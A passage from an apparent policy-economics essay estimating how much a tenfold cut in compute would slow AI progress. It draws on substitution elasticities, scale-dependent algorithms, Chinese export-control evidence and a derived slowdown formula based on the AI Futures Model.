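Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Tadepalli's equation. Labor can replace compute fairly easily when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, additional labor adds little without more compute.

The table starts with both inputs at 1 and sets γ at 0.45, so a 1% cut in compute reduces research effort by about 0.45% in every row.

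| Elasticity of substitution | Effort left with a tenth of the compute | Effort with a tenth of the compute and ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 51% | 407% |
| 1 | 35% | 126% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 22% |
| Close to 0 | 10% | 10% |

In the first two rows, a company that lost 90% of its chips could make up for the loss with enough extra labor, but in the last two rows no amount of hiring would be enough.

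Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it responds depends on σ:

Compute per employee = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at AI companies to be 2.58. It used headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and compute prices from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. With this elasticity, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by 28% (1.1^2.58), so the two inputs look like good substitutes.

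This version treats an operation as equally useful whatever the size of the models that researchers are working on. As the best models grow, however, an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore measures compute by the number of experiments near full size that a company can run:

Near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

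If a company has enough research compute for one full training run, it can run one full-size experiment. If results from runs a thousandth of that size carry over reliably to full size, it can run a thousand useful experiments instead.

Measured this way, compute has become more expensive. If full training runs grow tenfold while the price of an operation halves, an experiment of the same relative size costs five times as much. Over the period studied, the cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. Companies that could easily replace experiments with people would be expected to spend a shrinking share. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

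By Whitfill and Wu's own measures of uncertainty, both results rule out a value of 1, with the first above it and the second below, so the choice between the two versions matters far more than statistical noise. They point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed its estimate. The estimate changed enormously, which counts against the 2.58. The first version also attributes all the growth in compute purchases to falling prices, although companies had many other reasons to buy more during the investment boom of that period.

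The estimate near zero is no more reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, the only part of compute per employee that can still vary is headcount. The −0.10 therefore mainly shows that companies with similar training compute had similar headcounts, whatever the relative price of compute and labor. It is not direct evidence of how many experiments they ran.

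The exact fraction doesn't matter as long as it is stable over time. Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending on compute in 2024 raises doubts about both the fraction and its stability. The data are also thin, with 27 observations, two more than the company-years Whitfill and Wu list. The employee counts include all staff because the source doesn't separate researchers from sales staff.

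These weaknesses leave σ almost unknown, which matters most if AI systems take over research. Whitfill and Wu model whether automated researchers, which multiply as software improves, could keep improving it with a fixed stock of chips. With σ at 0.5 and γ at 0.45, even unlimited labor raises research effort by a factor of only 2.2 (1/0.45). Runaway progress would then require φ above 1, meaning that proportional gains get easier as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With σ above 1, runaway progress requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1.

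Other estimates give the elasticity of progress with respect to compute directly, without estimating σ. Tadepalli's figure of 0.45, which comes from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, implies that ten times as much compute speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a survey-based estimate that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, an elasticity of about 0.4. Both elasticities are below the 0.61 measured for supercomputer time.

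Survey respondents are judging a change that hardly anyone has experienced with everything else held equal. Their answers also describe an increase in compute, and a cut of the same size could have a much larger effect. If the elasticity stays at 0.4, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of research effort. If σ is 0.5 and γ is set at 0.67, so that ten times more compute still gives 2.5 times the effort, the same cut leaves 14%.

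### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Even an accurate value of σ would not settle the matter, because the benefit of an algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both at different sizes in a 2025 study described in Epoch AI's essay. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer at 10^15 operations and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations implies that algorithms had made training over 20,000 times more efficient.

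Most of that gain came from the Transformer and from a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, to the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other algorithms in the study contributed little. So some of the software progress that researchers measured in later years may have come from using old ideas at larger scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their main results five orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiments, which reached 10^18 operations. Their average of 2.23 times a year is also too low to explain a sixfold gain, perhaps because they did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning.

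If scale matters this much, a tenfold cut in training compute reduces effective compute by more than a factor of ten. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each word, is 1.1 times as efficient as the old design at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If this advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 3.1 times at 10^24. If a company then cut its training runs from 10^25 to 10^24 operations, its effective compute, measured against the old design, would fall by a factor of 13.

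Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, thinks that growth in the size of training runs exaggerates measured software progress only slightly. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, the software gain appears to be 3.3-fold. A fairer test would train the 2026 algorithms with the 10^25 operations that the company used in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

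The two figures are close because the company's training compute only tripled between the measurements. Estimates that compare algorithms across many years, during which training compute grew by orders of magnitude, would be much less accurate. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress and asks them to publish the figures that would show whether the guess is right.

Researchers can still find useful algorithms without much compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations by whether they help at every scale or mostly at large scale. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain:

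Compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs for the same performance

Researchers estimated gains of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, about 7 times for mixture of experts, and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, which lets a model skip most comparisons between words in a long text. They classified all three as dependent on large scale. Methods that help at any scale included rotary embeddings, which tell the model each word's position, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of the chips.

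Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes. The methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The other methods made the smaller models worse and performed about as well as the old methods in the larger ones. The researchers conclude that limits on hardware could slow progress but not stop it.

How much progress would continue is uncertain, because estimates of the small-scale gains differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of less than 1.5 times from five refinements, including rotary embeddings. The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in less time, so counting operations misses its benefit. Savings of this kind are also limited, because a company can't use more than 100% of its chips' capacity.

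The history of these innovations could make compute caps look less harmful than they are. The larger Transformer in the original 2017 paper took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train, roughly a four-millionth of 10^26, so even a very strict cap on single runs would have allowed it. But a list of successes leaves out the compute that researchers spent on ideas that failed, so it can't show whether the next important idea will take as little compute to find. Nobody could have scaled up the Transformer under a cap to discover how valuable it was, either.

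Researchers also learn from large runs which small-scale results to trust. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The mistake that Chinchilla corrected went unnoticed for years, probably because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant training many big models for comparison. A company cut to a tenth of its compute could still think of such a correction, but it would take far longer to confirm it.

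## Chip restrictions and compute shortages at AI companies

The closest real example of a compute reduction is in China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese AI developers have had to compete with American companies that can buy far more of them. Their progress gives some idea of how much scarce compute slows research, but they had workarounds that would not be available in a general reduction.

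### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. It has mostly tightened them, with some reversals.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs versions for China with slower connections between chips, such as the H800 |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to these versions |
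| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the new administration says it won't enforce it |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider applications to sell the H200, a more powerful chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries |

The loosening of US restrictions in January 2026 had less effect than it might have because Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100,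 so the chips in Hong Kong equal roughly a third of OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025. Part of China's current shortage therefore results from Beijing's import restrictions. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, which the controls on physical exports did not prevent. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites an estimate that foreign cloud services give them the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than half of OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025.

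That forecast predates the rule on rented chips, which took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is now necessary to supply chips to a data center, or a linked group of them, that provides more compute than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China. Data centers already over that limit have 90 days to obtain the license they need to continue.

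The rule could therefore take away compute that Chinese developers already use, which the controls on chip sales did not do. If BIS refuses most licenses, what happens after February 2027 will be better evidence about the effects of cutting compute than anything since 2022.

Smuggling makes China's chip supply harder to measure. The Singapore company Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

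Estimates of the gap in AI compute between the US and China agree fairly well. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one, while Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Chinese factories can't close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data center, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one.

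### How far behind Chinese models are

Despite this gap in compute, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score.

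On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The open-weight model's delay was 64 days when Moonshot released it on November 4. The delay grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, so it is shortest at release.

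The delay shows no clear trend. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. If four years of controls had steadily slowed Chinese developers, the delay should have lengthened.

The delay is somewhat longer by other measures. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, and Wang puts Chinese companies six to nine months behind. Raschka's comparison also leaves out Chinese models with private weights, which could shorten the delay, and unreleased American models, which could lengthen it.

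Factors other than compute also separate open-weight models from proprietary ones. Amazon, which faces no export controls, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1. At release it was 175 days behind the frontier, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

### Did scarcity help or hurt?

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s and adapted the model's design and the software to the slow connections between those chips.

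American developers also raise their efficiency quickly, by about sixfold a year on Epoch AI's main estimate, although they have far more chips. More efficient methods save money and allow larger models whether or not chips are scarce. Showing that scarcity helps would require evidence that Chinese developers improved their software faster than they otherwise would have, and by enough to make up for the missing compute.

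Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival. To match its effective compute, the rival would need software 3.5 times as efficient. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is a lead of about eight months (ln 3.5 / ln 6 = 0.70 years).

The opposite view is that Chinese companies would have done better with more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that the controls substantially slowed China's progress, even though officials often acted too late. It attributes the strong Chinese models to the fact that controls limit a whole country's use of AI more than any single training run.

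An H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Several Chinese companies each received 10,000 H200s, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a month or one of 10^26 in about ten months. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company with 10,000 chips can therefore train one strong model, but it has little computing power left for experiments and customers during the run.

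Parrack estimates that if two companies have equally capable models, the one with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. This implies an elasticity of about 0.51 (ln 1.9 / ln 3.5), close to the 0.45 in Tadepalli's equation. Parrack does not derive the estimate from the Chinese record.

The delay these figures imply depends on whether Chinese developers can use American methods. The table uses the previous section's example, in which effective compute grows 18-fold a year.

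| Assumption | Implied delay |
|---|---|
| Chinese developers have the same software, but their training runs are 3.5 times smaller | 5 months |
| Chinese developers have done separate research at 1/1.9 of American speed for four years | 23 months |

The observed delay of three to nine months fits the first row much better. The numbers are rough because compute ratios have changed over the four years and companies divide their chips differently. They still suggest that Chinese developers have kept their software close to the American level, and that they relied on more than their own experiments to do so.

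### Why the Chinese case understates the effect of a cut

A developer that learns new methods from its rivals can stay a constant distance behind them no matter how slow its own research is. Some of that learning comes from the many methods that AI researchers publish, and some comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

A joint report by two committee chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has asked policymakers to prevent distillation and to tighten the controls on compute. Congress and Anthropic both have reasons to emphasize copying, because Congress wants to defend American technology and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But even a modest flow of methods and training data would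 make the delay a poor measure of the effect of scarce compute.

The experience of Chinese developers is evidence about an isolated shortage. A general one, such as a treaty that cut every developer's compute, should do more harm because nobody would be ahead to learn from. A cut limited to American companies would probably slow Chinese progress too, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American methods and models to learn from. Parrack argues that an American company could match its Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its compute, but the rival might also slow down.

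The controls also limited the growth of Chinese compute without removing chips that companies already had. Suppose two companies start with 100 chips, and one quadruples its supply each year while the other doubles it. After two years they have 1,600 and 400 chips. The second company has a quarter of the first one's compute, but it never had to shut down experiments, dismiss staff or abandon projects. A company that fell from 1,600 chips to 400 would have to do all three at once.

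Chinese companies could also buy chips before each tightening, and RAND notes that chips suited to running models kept reaching China until 2025. Stockpiles delay the effect of restrictions, just as grants with several years left delayed the effect of budget cuts on scientists.

However, some of the delay at Chinese companies comes from lost staff rather than lost chips, which is a bias in the opposite direction. Wang writes that American companies attract many Chinese researchers partly because they offer access to much more compute. These researchers would have less reason to move if compute were reduced everywhere.

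*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, presented at a conference in April 2026, uses benchmark scores to address the question. It reports that performance gains followed each phase of the controls on Nvidia chips and proposes tests of how developers adapted. But scores rose quickly everywhere in these years, so gains after a restriction don't show that the restriction caused them. A persuasive estimate would need a comparison group of similar developers who faced no controls, which is very hard to find because Chinese companies have access to American methods.

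### The 2007 controls and the 18 excluded products

Economists studying an older set of export controls have found a good comparison group in the products that officials considered restricting but dropped. In June 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. Its draft list covered 77 product categories, but it removed 18 after considering companies' comments and each product's military relevance, the size of American exports and availability from other countries.

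*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of Chinese firms before and after the rule: those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and those that had imported only products in the 18 excluded categories. Its difference-in-differences design also controls for events that affected a whole county in a given year.

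| Outcome for firms that had imported controlled products | Change relative to the average before 2007 |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

The controls reduced imports overall because suppliers in other countries did not make up for the loss of American goods. Innovation increased quickly and the increase grew over time, concentrated in non-state firms. Domestic suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies, though from a low base, while their other patenting did not rise significantly.

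However, these firms patented more because they spent more, not because they became better at research. Their R&D spending rose slightly more than their patent applications did, so each dollar produced about 5% fewer applications than before (1.413/1.491).

The 2007 rule restricted goods that firms used in their business, but most firms could still hire engineers and equip a laboratory. Chips are an AI developer's main research input, so it can't respond to a shortage of them by running more experiments. The better comparison is between the Chinese suppliers of 2007 and Chinese chip companies today, which have gained customers that can't buy enough from Nvidia.

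The comparison between products could also exaggerate the effect. Officials kept the products with the most military relevance, which may belong to industries that Beijing would have supported anyway. The main equation compares firms in the same county but not in the same industry, so extra government money for those industries could raise R&D and patents even if the controls had no effect. Liu and colleagues also controlled for each firm's earlier growth and innovation and checked their results with two other methods of choosing comparison firms, which makes it less likely that the affected firms were already more dynamic.

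Similar responses have occurred elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that after China cut rare earth exports in 2010, innovation rose in foreign industries that depended on them. They also cite a study of Napoleonic France, where a trade blockade encouraged firms to adopt mechanized cotton spinning. The blockade caused a shortage, but it also protected French firms from foreign competitors.

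### Firms on the Entity List

Foreign organizations on the US Entity List can receive most American technology only if the exporter has a license. BIS has added over 1,300 Chinese firms to the list since 2013, including the phone and chip company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms on a U.S. export control list with other Chinese firms. Their difference-in-differences method allowed for firms joining the list in different years. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, and most of the effects lasted. Listing had no significant effect on solvency.

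Yet Albertson and colleagues also cite four recent studies in which listed firms increased their R&D intensity, patenting or other measures of innovation. The findings can both be true, partly because of how economists measure R&D intensity:

R&D intensity = R&D spending / revenue

A firm's R&D intensity, its R&D spending divided by its revenue, can rise even when that spending falls sharply. If revenue falls by 58% and R&D spending stays the same, intensity rises 2.4-fold (1/0.42). If intensity rises by only 50% after the same fall in revenue, R&D spending has fallen by 37% (0.42 × 1.5 = 0.63). Patent counts don't have this problem, but a firm can patent more while selling less, especially if it is trying to replace foreign components.

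Studies of Russian firms after 2014 found that sanctions reduced targeted firms' imports, but that their revenue and capital sometimes rose because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans. If Beijing supports listed firms' research in the same way, their patents could also increase while the market for their products shrinks.

The policies also differed. The 2007 rule covered certain products, and firms that used them could continue the rest of their business. Being on the Entity List restricts nearly everything a firm buys from the United States and may deter foreign customers. BIS often lists firms because they are strategically important, so listed firms may already have been developing differently from other firms.

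Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed firms moved business to new companies that were not on the list, so the 58% fall in revenue could overstate the damage. They conclude that listed firms have few ways to avoid depending on American supplies. But another study they cite found that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones, so how well firms adapt is still in dispute.

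These studies show that restricted firms can invent more and still do worse than they would have without the restrictions, so an increase in patents or R&D is weak evidence that a restricted firm is better off. Neither kind of study measures what an AI developer would lose.

### Shortages at American companies

American developers have also run short of chips, in their case because demand grew faster than supply. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers on its most expensive plan and expected to add tens of thousands of chips before offering it to others. The shortage delayed customers' access to a model that OpenAI had already trained, so it is weak evidence of how chip shortages affect research.

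Research may still have lost some of its share of compute to customers over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024, before the even split of 2025. But the company's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If R&D took 70% in 2024, its compute roughly tripled, from about 270,000 to 850,000. OpenAI's researchers received a smaller share but more compute overall, unlike the laboratories whose inputs were cut.

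Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, according to Parrack. A lack of chips did not cause these setbacks. The pauses and the canceled release followed safety problems, so OpenAI still had its chips and could use them for other work.

Developers with fewer chips may cut back mainly on experiments. In Denain and Wu's estimates, final training runs took a larger share of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, which have much less compute, than at OpenAI. A company needs a finished model to sell, but it can postpone experiments without customers noticing. Two small companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a young company might devote a larger share to final runs for other reasons. But if shortages do have this effect, a developer that lost compute could release a competitive model soon afterward and fall behind only later,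 because it lacked the better methods it would have found through the missing experiments.

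## Estimating the effect of a tenfold compute reduction

Direct estimates of how a tenfold compute cut would affect AI progress come from mathematical models. Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how quickly AI will automate AI research, give a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

These figures compare a company whose compute falls tenfold and stays there with one whose compute stays at its current level. A company whose compute kept growing would pull ahead much faster. The tenfold cut applies equally to all three uses of R&D compute (experiments, AI agents doing research, and final training runs).

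### Training as a flow

The model treats AI progress as one long training run. Each year the company adds effective compute to its best model:

Yearly increase in E = T × S

E is effective compute, T is the number of operations the company spends on training each year, and S is software efficiency. Dividing by E gives the speed of progress:

Growth rate of E = T × S / E

Software efficiency follows a second equation:

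Growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β, which equals 1 − φ in Whitfill and Wu's notation, sets how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. At β = 1, doubling software efficiency halves the rate at which the same research effort improves it.

The original AI Futures Model defined effective compute more simply, as all the training compute ever used multiplied by current software efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly but is misleading after a sudden cut. Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and uses another 100 a year, while software efficiency starts at 1 and doubles within a year. For simplicity, assume the cut doesn't slow software progress.

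| Way of calculating effective compute | At the time of the cut | A year later, without the cut | A year later, with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute × current software, with past compute left alone | 100 | 400 | 220 |
| Total compute × current software, with past compute also cut tenfold | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Each operation counted at the software efficiency of its time | 100 | 244 | 114 |

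The top row understates the effect of the cut because it applies new algorithms to operations the company performed before those algorithms existed. The middle row overstates the effect because the company still has the weights of its best model, and with them the benefit of the compute used in training. In the bottom row, the company keeps what it has but can apply new algorithms only as fast as its remaining chips allow.

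The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters had not been accounting for the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, and that they may have missed similar things. They also wanted the new version to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

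We compare two companies when each reaches the same level of effective compute. One has its full compute and the other has a tenth as much. N is the slowdown factor, and m is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort.

The restricted company progresses N times more slowly, and its T is a tenth as large. Since the growth rate is T × S / E and E is the same for both, its software must be better:

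Software of the restricted company / software of the other = 10 / N

It took longer to get there and relied more on algorithms, so it has found more of them. That makes further improvements harder to find, and it also has less research effort to find them with. Its software therefore improves more slowly by this factor:

m × (10 / N)^β

After a while, software and effective compute grow in a fixed ratio at both companies. The slowdown in software must then equal the slowdown in overall progress:

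N = m × (10 / N)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

N is a weighted average of m and 10 on a logarithmic scale. If β is close to 0, N is close to m, because the company can make up for lost training compute with better software. If β is very large, N approaches 10.

The survey-based estimate for AI is that ten times as much experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, which suggests an m of 2.5. N is then 5.0 at β = 1 and 6.3 at β = 2. The simulated median of 6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

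For a cut by some other factor c, with e as the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, the formula becomes:

N = c^((e + β)/(1 + β))

At e = 0.4, halving compute slows progress by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 1.7 at β = 2.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The formula gets close to that model's median with two, so most of the model's detail matters little for this purpose. But the estimate is then only as accurate as those two values. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

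Most of the uncertainty about N comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving. For a given growth rate of research effort, faster software progress implies a lower β, meaning that ideas are becoming harder to find at a slower rate. Estimates of yearly software gains range from twofold to fiftyfold, so β is poorly known. The other main source of uncertainty is the elasticity of software progress with respect to experiment compute.

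### Why progress falls tenfold and then partly recovers

On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth while S and E are unchanged, so progress immediately slows tenfold. Research effort has fallen only 2.5-fold, so software keeps improving faster than effective compute accumulates. The ratio T × S / E therefore rises, and progress speeds up until the slowdown settles at N.

The table works this through for β = 1 and m = 2.5, assuming that research effort is constant after the cut.

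| Growth in effective compute since the cut | Slowdown at that point | Total time taken, compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | – |
| 2-fold | 6.3 times | 7.5 times |
| 10-fold | 5.2 times | 5.9 times |
| 100-fold | 5.0 times | 5.3 times |

N therefore understates the effect of a short restriction. If effective compute normally grows 18-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes less than a year. Under the restriction, the company would take nearly six times as long to achieve that gain, even though N is 5.

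The slowdown depends only a little on when the cut comes. With median parameters, the simulated slowdown factor ranges from 5.2 to about 6 across capability levels. It is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can take over all of a company's coding.

These figures are too low because they assume a single continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, for example to use a different design, and a company with a tenth of its compute needs ten times as long to get back to where it was.

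### Frozen compute and growing compute

An AI company's compute normally grows, so a government or developer considering a reduction would want to compare it with continued growth. In one run of the AI Futures Model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Three years of progress then take twelve, a fourfold slowdown without any cut in compute. A freeze at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because by then the company has most of the compute it needs. The forecasters have since shortened their timelines, so the ratios are more useful than the dates.

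A fourfold slowdown from the freeze and a fivefold slowdown from the cut multiply to make progress roughly 20 times slower than the trend, so three years of progress would take about 60. A cut shortly before full automation would slow progress by a factor of ten or less. The 60 years is not a literal forecast, since the calculation assumes that nothing else changes for decades.

Compute growth could slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to increase their commitments about tenfold at a time and check the returns before going further. Projects also take longer to plan and build as they get bigger.

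In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how a compute slowdown would affect AI capability. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model rests on two assumptions. Time horizon depends only on effective training compute, and software improves according to the same kind of equation as in the AI Futures Model, with experiment compute as the only input to research. OpenAI's compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025. Given the assumptions, this means that the two growth rates are proportional:

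Growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

If compute growth halves, time horizons take 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their training methods and differ mainly in compute. As the theory predicts, a tenfold increase in compute had roughly the same effect in both families, multiplying the time horizon by about 2.8 (an elasticity of 0.454). The gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and many of the time horizons were inferred from other tests. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

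They then applied the equation to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one month, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Tasks of one month, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| Tasks of one week, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Tasks of one week, 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

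The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. The forecast also depends heavily on a spending plan that OpenAI drew up before 2026.

Leaving out researchers' labor changes the estimate little. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if staff numbers keep growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI systems that speed up research is more serious. The model doesn't allow AI to accelerate its own development without more chips, so it would overestimate the delays if such acceleration began before 2030.

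Whitfill and colleagues didn't model a sudden cut, but their equations imply a much smaller effect if compute can grow again afterward. If a company's compute falls tenfold and then resumes growing fourfold a year, the company drops back to the compute it had 1.7 years earlier (ln 10 / ln 4), and after a transition it stays about 1.7 years behind its old path. If compute were frozen at the lower level, the delay would keep growing, so a limit on compute is far stricter than a one-time loss of the same size.

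Their figures can also be used to check N. They cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labor has a weight of 0.67 in research and compute 0.33, and a 1% increase in both inputs eventually makes software 0.95% more efficient. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, β is about 1.05 and m is 2.1, so N is 4.7. If people working in parallel duplicate so much work that doubling both inputs raises effort by only 41%, N falls to 2.8. That is below the 80% interval from the simulations, which suggests that the interval's lower end is too high.

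### If the compute comes back

The same equations give the speed of progress after a restriction ends. This is a calculation from the formula, and the simulations didn't test it. At any given capability level, the restricted company has 10/N times the software efficiency of a company that was never restricted. When it gets all its chips back, T returns to normal and so does research effort, but the better software remains:

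Speed after restoration / speed of the unrestricted company = 10 / N

At N = 5 the company moves twice as fast as the unrestricted company did at the same capability, and at N = 6 it moves 1.7 times as fast, but it is still far behind in calendar time. The speedup fades because the company has already made the easier software improvements. In the worked case with β = 1, a company that gets its compute back after a tenfold gain in effective compute eventually recovers a little over a quarter of the time it lost. A backlog of untested ideas would speed up the recovery.

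A restriction that lets chips accumulate is riskier. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticizes the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China deal, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, all that compute would be available for AI research at once.

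The formula for N can be run in reverse to estimate the effect of more compute. With 100 times the compute and an e of 0.4, progress would be fastest at the start, then settle at about 25 times its speed with the 2030 supply if β = 1, or 40 times if β = 2. No one has experience with increases this large, and the estimates ignore the time a company would need to reorganize around so many chips. Still, they show that ending a restriction needs as much planning as starting one, especially if chip production continues.

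### Elasticities from science over a tenfold cut

Studies of scientists measure papers or citations, which correspond most closely to research effort in the AI model. Raising 10 to the power of each elasticity therefore gives a value of m, which the formula converts into a slowdown factor.

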